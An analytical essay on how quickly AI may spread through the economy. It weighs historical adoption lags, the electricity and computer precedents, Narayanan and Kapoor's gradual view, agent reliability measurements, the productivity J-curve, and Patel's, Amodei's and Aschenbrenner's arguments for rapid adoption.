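Adoption lags fell everywhere, but faster outside the rich countries, so the gap in arrival times narrowed while the gap in intensity of use widened. Poorer countries now get a new technology soon after richer ones, but they use much less of it. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends can account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the groups from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival mattered more in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use in the twentieth.

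Individual technologies often depart from the trend in intensity, as the figures for cars and personal computers suggest. Outside the rich countries, the year of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation. The trend may also be ending. Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies and found that the gap in intensity has begun to close for those that appeared after 2000. They estimated the average adoption lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000.

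The adoption lag projected for AI depends on whether lags are assumed to fall by a fixed number of years or by a fixed percentage. If they kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from the internet's six years, the average country's lag would be negative for any technology invented after about 1997, which is impossible. Comin and Mestieri instead fit a constant percentage fall of about 1 percent for each later year of invention. Extended to 2019, that trend gives a lag of roughly eight years, about half of what Fink and colleagues found for recent technologies. Even eight years is too long for chatbots, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. But an adoption lag near zero is a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy, since countries now differ mainly in how much they use a technology after it arrives.

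### From past technologies to AI

Comparing AI with earlier technologies usually starts with choosing a year zero for each. Esposito and Zhang, of the AI training company micro1, distinguish the scientific breakthrough, the first usable product, and the version that became a mass standard, and they count from the first usable product. For electricity this is the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896. For computers it is the first mass-market PCs in 1977, for the internet its commercial opening in 1995, and for AI it is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By this count, generative AI had spread among US workers about as far after seven years as the internet had at a similar age. The PC took sixteen years to reach that level.

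Comparing technologies at matching stages is fairer than counting each from its invention, but the choice of stages is debatable. Few people used GPT-2 for their jobs, and if ChatGPT was the first usable product, AI reached the same stage in three and a half years, about twice as fast. It took more than thirteen years if we count from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that Esposito and Zhang treat as the breakthrough.

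The date for electricity is no more certain. Frank Sprague introduced reliable industrial motors in 1885, and 250 of them were running in US cities by late 1886. Esposito and Zhang say that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after Niagara, but that was about 21 years after the first factory used one.

The choice of starting date also affects the measured delay before productivity growth rose. Productivity growth jumped in US manufacturing around 1919, after the introduction of electricity, and picked up across US business around 1995, after the introduction of the computer. The table applies those two delays to AI.

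| Clock starts at | Electricity, to 1919 | Computer, to 1995 | Same delays applied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (1882, 1971, 2012) | 37 years | 24 years | 2036 to 2049 |
| First usable product (1896, 1977, 2019) | 23 years | 18 years | 2037 to 2042 |
| The same, but with ChatGPT (2022) for AI | 23 years | 18 years | 2040 to 2045 |

Two past cases cannot support a forecast, but they do show a problem with taking the figure of "about forty years" for electricity and applying it to AI from 2022. Doing so combines the earliest possible start for electricity with a late start for AI, which alone can add well over a decade to the estimate.

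How long a technology seems to take to spread depends as much on what is measured as on the starting date. Counting from 1977, a quarter of US workers were using computers after seven years, but productivity growth picked up only after 18 years, and about 40 percent of households owned a PC after 22. Electric service took 26 years to reach a similar share of homes, counting from the Niagara Falls power station. Internet access reached that share of households in five years.

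Esposito and Zhang's workplace comparison also mixes different measures, as they acknowledge. For computers and AI, they count the people who use the technology, however little they use it. For electricity, they count the capacity of the motors, which is closer to a measure of intensity. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of US work hours it assisted, which was roughly 6 percent in mid-2026. Seven years after GPT-2, AI's spread resembles the internet's when measured by number of users, but is closer to the electric motor's when measured by amount of use.

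The choice of cases is another weakness. Electricity became the standard example partly because David's account of its delay was so striking. Economists have also classed lasers, railways, the waterwheel and the factory system as general-purpose technologies, and David and Wright worried that history may not have been long enough to contain so many revolutions. Larger datasets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Comin and Mestieri chose the 25 technologies with the best records from a set of 104, and all 25 were major technologies that spread widely.

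Even a fair sample of two technologies would prove little. If half of all general-purpose technologies raised productivity growth within ten years of their first usable product, there would still be a one-in-four chance that two picked at random both took longer.

The precedents are most useful for judging which claims about AI would be unusual. The internet reached about two fifths of American workers in six years, so wide use of AI within a decade would not be unusual, and the gradual view can't rest on slow adoption. Neither electricity nor the computer came close to producing a jump in productivity growth across the economy within two or three years of a usable product, so anyone who expects this of AI needs to explain why it would be different.

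Proponents of the rapid view reply that AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Past cases can't test this claim, because neither the electric motor nor the computer could plan its own introduction. Engineers had to work out how to rebuild factories around the motor, and managers had to work out how to reorganise offices around the computer.

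## Why would AI spread over decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, even if it can help with its own introduction, because they think most of the delay comes from outside the technology. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that each stage between the laboratory and society has its own speed limit. Researchers can run short of hardware or concentrate on the same few ideas. Developers need experience of real use, which builds up slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Users have to change their habits, firms have to reorganize, and governments have to change their laws.

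Product development and use also depend on each other, so each can delay the other. This feedback loop took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take about as long for AI.

The limit on invention matters least to the argument, because the later limits would apply even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about this one. The rate of AI publication doubles in under two years, but they cite Johan Chu and James Evans, whose analysis of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field may now be stuck on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

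Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage, in which organisations restructure, to be the slowest. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the transcript of a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said this stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering. Some of the restructuring needs collective action, which is harder to predict than changes in habits. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide to their views, also in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks the AI revolution could take a century, partly because society now resists change more than it did in earlier revolutions.

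### Safety and the sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's first evidence comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they might be used. Another possible reason is that complex models predict such things little better than simple ones, in which case organisations lose little by waiting to adopt them.

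Their main example of a safety failure is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but an outside study, summarised in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, found that it caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its positive predictions were correct. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so this input made the tool look accurate on past records but didn't help warn doctors who had no suspicion yet.

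Researchers often rate sepsis prediction tools by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results from outside tests of the first version of Epic's tool ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital could not rely on another hospital's results.

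Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own records. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The risk score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so each hospital has to find its own setting.

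The original failure suggests that developers can't tell how well a tool works until hospitals use it. Narayanan and Kapoor instead blame errors that are hard to spot in complex models. That explanation doesn't fit well, because Wong and colleagues describe the first version as a form of logistic regression, an old and fairly simple method, and the second version, which works better, is more complex.

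The case is also poor evidence that adoption is slow. Hospitals adopted the first version quickly, and health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally. Making the tool good and replacing the bad version took a long time. The second version came four years after the first, and another four years passed before anyone published a test of it across several outside health systems. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

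### What developers can't learn in a laboratory

Much of what an organisation knows is not written down. For example, an experienced insurance claims handler may know which surveyor's reports need a second look. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can't pick up such knowledge just by reading text, so developers will have to go through the feedback loop separately in each sector, and for complex work perhaps in each organisation. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies, or laws may forbid it, in which case lessons from one insurer would be of little use at another.

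Some knowledge doesn't exist yet, and the only way to get it is to experiment on people. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will, and should, refuse to let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. This is a strong reason to expect slow progress in medicine or economic policy. The argument is much weaker for bookkeeping or translation, where a firm can test an AI system on last year's work without putting anyone at risk.

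Laboratory tests are a poor substitute for real use. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering and applying legal knowledge, which is what language models are best at. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to score because it has no single right answer, but automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles skilled professional work.

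If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about benchmarks, benchmark results are a bad reason to expect rapid change, but that alone doesn't make slow change likely. Their point supports the gradual view mainly because it implies a slower feedback loop, since developers who can't measure usefulness in the laboratory have to build a product and test it with professionals at work. When the two wrote in April 2025, such tests generally showed modest benefits, with AI helping workers more often than replacing them.

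### The capability-reliability gap

An AI system may do a task correctly some of the time but not reliably enough for people to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major obstacle to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. The gap also slows learning from real use, because an unreliable agent can do damage while its developers learn from its mistakes. Self-driving cars needed over two decades of gradually harder driving, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

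Narayanan and Kapoor later helped to measure the gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. Each model tried each task five times under the same conditions, and then again with reworded instructions, faulty tools or changed data formats. The researchers also asked the models how confident they were in their work.

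One of their twelve measures, consistency, shows why an accuracy score is not enough. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three, while a second agent has a 70 percent chance of success at every task. Both have an accuracy of 70 percent, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.16. A firm could give the first agent the seven tasks it always completes and stop checking them, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

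Accuracy rose steeply over the two years of model releases, but Narayanan reports that overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

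The overall score had limited room to rise because most models were already near the maximum on two components that make up two ninths of it. But even if the whole gain came from the other seven ninths, those components rose by only about 6 to 13 points on average. The choice of tests is a bigger worry, because Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and set up the agent in one way for each. Reliability may have improved faster in other kinds of work.

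Reliability matters more when no one checks the work. An agent that unpredictably fails one time in ten can be useful to someone who reviews its output, but a firm couldn't leave it to issue refunds alone. Narayanan says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working without people. If so, AI could spread quickly as an assistant while automation lagged well behind.

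### If AI methods improved arbitrarily fast

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Suppose a product needs ten rounds of improvement before a cautious industry will depend on it, and each round takes six months of development followed by eighteen months of use. The process takes 20 years. If AI cut development time to nothing, it would still take 15.

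The example assumes that better AI doesn't change the rest of the loop. If a more capable system needed three rounds instead of ten, and development took no time, the process would take four and a half years. It would also be shorter if AI could learn enough from a few weeks of use, or if what it learned at one hospital applied at the next.

The argument therefore needs a premise about where the limits lie. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide states that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI can't remove an external limit by improving its own design. The words "should be" make the premise partly a recommendation, and a society that wanted AI to spread faster could choose to lift some of these limits.

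Some limits on AI's spread are clearly external to the AI. A better model doesn't make a patient's tumour respond sooner or a parliament sit more often. Unwritten knowledge is harder to classify because, although it is in employees' heads, an AI that could learn on the job might acquire it in months, as new employees do.

Reliability is at least partly a property of the AI system itself, though Narayanan's keynote lists it among the barriers that will not be solved in the lab. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan, found that recent models had become noticeably better at judging their own chances of success and at avoiding harmful actions, and they suggest that developers had deliberately trained for this. If so, labs can make AI somewhat more reliable. The claim about arbitrarily fast progress is most convincing for the limits set by laws, institutions and experiments on people, and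 least convincing for reliability.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will have sudden effects when it crosses some capability threshold, because industries will still need many complementary innovations. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Narayanan repeated the caveat in 2026, saying that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity makes future effects very different from past ones.

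### Where the decades come from

None of these limits implies a specific number of years. A loop that depends on real-world experience could take five years or fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of "decades" on the history of earlier technologies, so the rapid camp can object that AI, unlike the electric motor, could help to install itself.

Narayanan argues that AI won't work as a drop-in replacement for workers, just as electric power didn't work well as one for steam. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, he expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now". He says AI companies can't do this for everyone else, any more than electric utilities could redesign their customers' factories. Unlike electricity, however, AI could itself help customers plan the reorganisation.

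The history of electricity provides evidence for both views. Factory owners were slow to electrify mainly because their old plants still worked and electricity was still expensive, and a machine that could design a better factory would not have changed either fact. However, an office that adopts AI seldom has to replace its building. AI's ability to plan would speed up working out what to do, but it would do less to get people to agree to the changes, pay for them and give up their old jobs.

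Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI has so far spread unusually fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they argue in their guide that these were curious early users and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

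Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples has held up less well. They took ChatGPT's apparent growth from 100 million to only 200 million users in the following year as a sign that growth had slowed sharply once the early enthusiasts had joined. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, though this figure still doesn't measure how intensively people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access to new products has probably made diffusion slightly faster. In 2025 they promised a detailed analysis of diffusion speed, but as of August 2026 *The newsletter at a glance*, their list of their most important essays, didn't include one.

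### Could new firms replace the slow ones?

New firms can change an economy by taking customers from existing firms, even if the existing firms don't change. The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised this possibility with Narayanan in a 2026 interview for Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. Mounk granted that existing companies are hard to reform and want a person they can blame or fire when something goes wrong, but suggested that a company built around AI from the start might need far less human judgement. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept that change will be slow but expect it to go further than he does.

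Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply in 2026 is about accountability. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, they divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI reduces the time spent on execution, but someone still has to decide what is worth doing, check the result and answer for it. They argue that greater capability alone won't automate the deciding and delivering layers. Narayanan puts each of the three layers at about a third of the work. If execution took no time and the other layers stayed the same, a worker could do one and a half times as much, which is a large gain but far from replacing the worker.

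This explains why people would stay involved, but not why so many would have to. A customer may insist that a named lawyer stand behind a contract without caring whether that lawyer stands behind ten contracts a week or a thousand. A new firm could employ a few accountable people, have each oversee a great deal of AI work, and charge less than its older rivals. Its success would depend on how far customers, insurers and courts trusted so few people to supervise so much work. New firms would also have to win licences and customers, so they would probably shorten the delay more in advertising than in banking.

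Narayanan's other reply is that people should not let such firms go too far. In the keynote he said that a world in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI behaves as its designers intended. He thinks it will take policy and politics to prevent that world, so he evidently doesn't think slow diffusion rules it out.

### The productivity J-curve

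Productivity statistics may not settle the argument, because a technology could be changing the economy quickly without showing up in them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A general-purpose technology needs complementary investment, such as new procedures and training, and national accounts miss much of this. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making the investment and too high when it pays off. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a letter J.

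Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth one unit a year. For three years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. Their redesign is worth 10 units a year, but statisticians don't count it, so measured output falls to 90. After three years, the firm owns new procedures worth 30 units. The ten workers then go back to making goods, and the procedures add 6 units a year, a return of 20 percent. The table divides output by the inputs used to make it, first as statisticians would measure them and then with the redesign included.

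| | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | Productivity with everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Year 4 onwards | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity drops by 10 percent and then jumps by 18 percent, from 0.90 to 1.06. The last column doesn't change, because in the later years the firm uses 100 units of labour and 6 units' worth of services from its new procedures to produce 106 units of goods. This example assumes that the redesign earns only the ordinary return on an investment. If AI earned more, true productivity would rise as well, and the final jump would be bigger.

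The effect can be large. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted US figures for unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software, their estimate of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level.

The J-curve predicts the order of events but not how long they take. In the second year of the example, a statistician would see output of 90 whether the gains were going to arrive in two years, in twenty, or never. A faster transformation could look worse at first. If the firm put 20 workers on the redesign and finished in half the time, measured output would initially fall to 80.

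Weak early statistics are therefore compatible with the gradual view, with a rapid transformation that is just beginning, and with a disappointing technology. Researchers would get better evidence by measuring the hidden investment directly, for example by counting the hours firms spend on redesign and training. They could also check whether the firms that reorganise first outperform the rest.

Brynjolfsson himself does not expect AI to take decades to spread. He has publicly bet that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Robert Gordon, an economist who doubts that digital technology will bring back rapid growth, took the other side.

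## Why would advanced AI spread within years?

People who expect AI to spread within years think tools like electricity and the computer are the wrong precedent. A factory owner who bought an electric motor still had to work out where to put the machines. An employer who hires a worker provides a desk, a login and a manager, and the worker figures out most of the rest. If very capable AI turns out to be more like the worker than the motor, firms already know how to adopt it.

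### Labour instead of equipment

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour and capital, such as buildings and machines. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argues that this habit leads economists to treat AGI as another machine. Byrnes defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies. AGI in this sense is more like labour, so Byrnes compares it to skilled and enterprising immigrants, who look for openings, learn local habits and sometimes start businesses without anyone redesigning the economy around them.

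Forecasts of how fast AI will spread depend largely on what AI is compared to. In *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* (2024), Jason Crawford points out that farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. One commenter on the essay accepts that forecast if AI is like earlier technologies, but argues that integration should take "years, months, even weeks" if AI is like an educated and enterprising immigrant. The commenter adds that no existing AI fits that description.

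In another reply, the writer who runs the website Gwern.net distinguishes complements from substitutes. A complement makes existing workers more productive, so its spread depends on how fast they learn to use it. A substitute replaces them, so the buyer only has to change suppliers. Railways were partly a complement to horses, and Crawford notes that horse numbers at first rose as railways spread, because goods still had to get from the station to farms and houses. As an example of substitution, the writer describes wanting decorative initial letters, which could have taken months and cost thousands of dollars to commission from artists. When image generators became good enough, the writer stopped looking for an artist the same night. But this was one person making a low-risk purchase, and a hospital would have to take much more care in replacing its nurses.

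An AI that could replace any worker might still take a long time to do so. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. If it does, it will also take any new jobs that automation creates. The blogger assumes that AI will "end up" doing whatever it does better than people, but does not say how long that would take. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the comparison with electricity because AI imitates thinking instead of assisting it. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

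### Why an AI might be easier to hire than a person

In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives further reasons to expect AI to spread quickly. A new AI worker could read a firm's files in minutes and absorb the skills that the firm's other AI workers had acquired.

Hiring is also risky. Patel compares it to a "lemons market", in which buyers struggle to tell good products from bad ones before paying. If a firm needs 20 good employees and only half of its new hires work out, it has to hire about 40 people and let 20 go. With AI, the firm could try ten systems and run 20 copies of the best one.

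However, every copy of an AI has the same flaws. Twenty copies might all misread the same clause in a contract, whereas 20 clerks make different mistakes and can catch some of one another's. A short trial could also miss the kind of inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured. A firm would therefore have to vet an AI more thoroughly than it vets a person, although it could spread the cost over all the copies.

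### Slow uptake as evidence of missing ability

This comparison with hiring is the basis of Patel's "cope" argument, which blames slow uptake on abilities that present models lack.

Patel thinks the main ability current AI models lack is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day. Employers value people because they can pick up these tasks without a training programme for each one.

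Patel has had the same problem producing the podcast. He told Amodei in the February 2026 interview that language models did about a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but that he couldn't coach them to improve as he could an employee. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like.

This makes Patel sceptical about present models and very optimistic about later ones. In the December 2025 essay, he expected human-level learning on the job to take perhaps another five to ten years. After that, copies of an AI could work in many firms and pool what they learned. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives a second reason to expect a late surge. A few exceptional people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Comparing AI with the median worker therefore exaggerates what it can contribute now, but its effects could be explosive once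 it matches the best people.

Test results are consistent with Patel's view that doing set tasks is different from doing a job, but they don't prove it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts and meant to represent realistic work tasks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI sees this as a failure of the benchmark, in line with Patel's view, but the same mismatch would appear if AI could do the jobs and firms were slow to use it.

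Patel's inference also depends on the claim that capable AI would spread quickly, so slow uptake cannot be evidence for that claim. Part of his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about labels. Patel defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. An AI that couldn't learn a firm's unwritten rules would not meet that definition, so Patel would say it lacked a capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor would see a barrier to diffusion. But security reviews and licensing rules remain however the terms are defined. A better test of whether capable AI would spread quickly is how fast large firms adopt a product that already works and is easy to install.

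### Amodei's account of delays inside firms

Amodei described such a case when Patel put the "cope" argument to him. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is very easy to set up, and Amodei sees no reason for developers at large companies to start using it later than those at start-ups. Yet start-ups adopt such products many months before large firms do. He described a firm with 3,000 developers deciding whether to spend $50 million.

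| Source of delay | What has to happen, in Amodei's account | How much better AI would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | The purchase has to get through the legal department | Somewhat, but a person still has to accept the risk |
| Security and compliance | The tool has to pass checks, and staff have to change permissions | Somewhat, though a more powerful agent may need stricter checks |
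| Budget | Leaders who don't follow AI closely have to see why the cost makes sense | Somewhat, because larger gains are easier to justify |
| Explanation and roll-out | Leaders have to explain the tool to people two levels down and plan its introduction | A little |
| Old software | Someone has to rewrite programs that check code before its release | A great deal |

Amodei said that the model can rewrite old software, but someone has to tell it to. An AI with permission to find and fix such obstacles could remove this delay. It would have a harder time with delays caused by people wanting to decide for themselves.

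These delays also expose a weakness in Patel's comparison with hiring. Firms hire people quickly because they already have contracts, budgets and security rules for employees. A firm would need new ones for its first AI worker, which later copies could then use. Most of the delay might therefore occur only once in each firm. That suggests a delay of months or a few years rather than decades, unless each large increase in AI's abilities forces the firm to repeat its reviews.

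Amodei still expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology. He said large banks and drug companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than such firms usually adopt new products, and that many were taking shortcuts in their purchasing procedures. They had moved more slowly when Anthropic offered them only its ordinary API, which lets customers' own programs use the models. The difference suggests that firms adopt AI faster when they have less to build themselves. He also pointed to Anthropic's fast-growing revenue.

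Amodei applies the same reasoning to a "country of geniuses in a data center", AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He thinks even this would not be "an infinitely compelling product". His example of slow diffusion is curing diseases. COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the general public, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. He expects AI to spread more easily through most of the economy, and would allow perhaps another year or two for robotics.

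Claude Code is an unusually favourable case for fast adoption because its users are technical, they can often test its work automatically, and, as Patel pointed out, a codebase contains much of what a new programmer needs to learn. Amodei is also describing his own customers. Other kinds of work will probably take longer with AI of similar quality, so the delay of many months is closer to a minimum than an average. But a delay that short is still evidence against the idea that large organisations always need decades to adopt something useful.

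### AI that does its own integration

The delays Amodei describes would shrink if AI did more of the work needed to adopt it. In one reply to Crawford, integration takes a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, so it would finish sooner if AI supplied those hours.

How far it falls depends on Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned in connection with AI's contribution to AI research. If AI can speed up a share p of a process by a factor of s, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

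1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a firm needs 24 months to introduce AI, 18 for technical work and six for approvals and persuasion. The technical share, p, is then 0.75. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the whole process takes 7.8 months, which is about three times as fast. Even if AI did the technical work instantly, approvals and persuasion would still take six months. In a firm where technical work took six months and approvals and persuasion took 18, instant technical work would cut the total only from 24 months to 18.

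AI's ability to integrate itself should speed adoption most where technical work causes most of the delay, as it may when an office replaces its accounting software. AI could also save time on persuading employees by writing training materials and answering their questions. It would help less with a pay dispute or a board vote.

### New firms and rival states

When Amodei described the delays, Patel replied that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want the AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. A new company has no old software to rewrite and no existing staff to persuade.

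Suppose an established firm spends $100 to serve each customer, $60 of it on office work. A new firm whose AI does the same office work for $6 could serve each customer for $46. If it charged $75, it would make a profit of $29 per customer, while the older firm would lose $25 per customer by matching that price. The older firm would have to change quickly or shrink, and customers would get the cheaper service either way. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes makes the related argument that smaller producers can undercut a large one if it becomes bloated and inefficient.

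Patel recognised that clinical trials could still hold up an AI-run drug company. He noted that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, which suggests that better drugs would reduce the time lost to failures. Amodei expected trials to become much faster but still take time. New firms would still need customers' trust and people who can be held accountable, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

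Competition between states could add to the pressure to adopt AI quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction and not slow their defensive work while adversaries improve their ability to attack. A government that agreed would have a reason to buy AI early and clear obstacles to its use. The pressure would probably affect armies, intelligence agencies and AI developers most, since a military rival gives a country little reason to hurry AI into its schools or courts.

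A technology that can substitute for workers does not always spread quickly. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel in 2026 that automating telephone operators' work took 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, even though the technology already existed. But telephone companies had to install new switching equipment in one exchange after another, and most of their customers could not move to a rival. An AI that works through an ordinary computer needs no new equipment at the customer's office, although it does need chips and energy elsewhere.

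### Waiting for the drop-in worker

Even if firms are slow to use today's AI, they might adopt its successors all at once. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who arrived five minutes ago and knows nothing about the company. He expected such models to become "drop-in remote workers" once they could take in a company's documents and conversations, keep working on a problem for the equivalent of weeks or months, and use a computer as people do.

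To use models that fall short of a drop-in worker, firms must change their procedures and build software around the models. Aschenbrenner calls this tedious work "schlep", and a drop-in worker would require far less of it. He thinks the schlep may take longer than the remaining improvements to AI, so drop-in workers could arrive before firms have made full use of the earlier models. In that case, he expects the economic value of AI to jump.

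A firm that shared Aschenbrenner's expectation of fast progress could sensibly delay adopting present AI, though he does not say that firms will do so on purpose. Suppose the firm could spend $6 million and 18 months redesigning its work around present AI, and would then save $4 million a year. If drop-in workers made the redesign worthless three years from now, the firm would break even. If they arrived in two years, it would lose $4 million, and if they took six, it would gain $12 million.

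Before the jump in capability, Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to distinguish from the gradual view, because both allow for years in which firms use AI less than they could. Comparing firms when a much more capable model appears would give better evidence. Aschenbrenner's account would look right if firms that had done little to prepare could use the model almost as well as those that had reorganised. If the reorganised firms gained much more, complementary investment would still matter.

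The jump also depends on drop-in ability arriving fairly suddenly, and so far it has come in stages. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to 65–70 percent in 15 months, but that computer use still had to become more reliable and was holding back deployment. The task lengths that METR measures have also grown from one model to the next. If AI becomes able to do one kind of job after another, adoption could be fast without a single economy-wide jump.

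*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, found his scenarios with dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. His prediction about adoption also depends on how organisations behave, so his record on hardware offers limited support for it. He accepts that rules and social choices could slow AI's introduction in medicine and law. But he thinks automating AI research alone would be enough to start very rapid progress, which could then remove the remaining technical obstacles.

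### How far does the comparison with immigrants hold?

Even very able immigrants don't always integrate quickly, because ability is only one of the things that decide how soon they get suitable work. One person who replied to Crawford doubts that the median immigrant integrates in weeks or months. An experienced banker might move abroad and soon run an important desk at JPMorgan, but many immigrants start with odd jobs. A foreign doctor may know how to treat patients and still wait years for a licence.

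Immigrants also usually arrive in small numbers compared with the existing workforce. If one person joins a team of 100, the others can explain how things work and notice mistakes. Patel, by contrast, imagines billions of human-like AIs. A manager who can check the work of ten people can't check the work of ten thousand AIs in the same way, so the firm would need new forms of supervision. Better AIs could train and check one another, which might make each one easier to absorb. But firms would also have a reason to use more of them, so the total might become harder to absorb.

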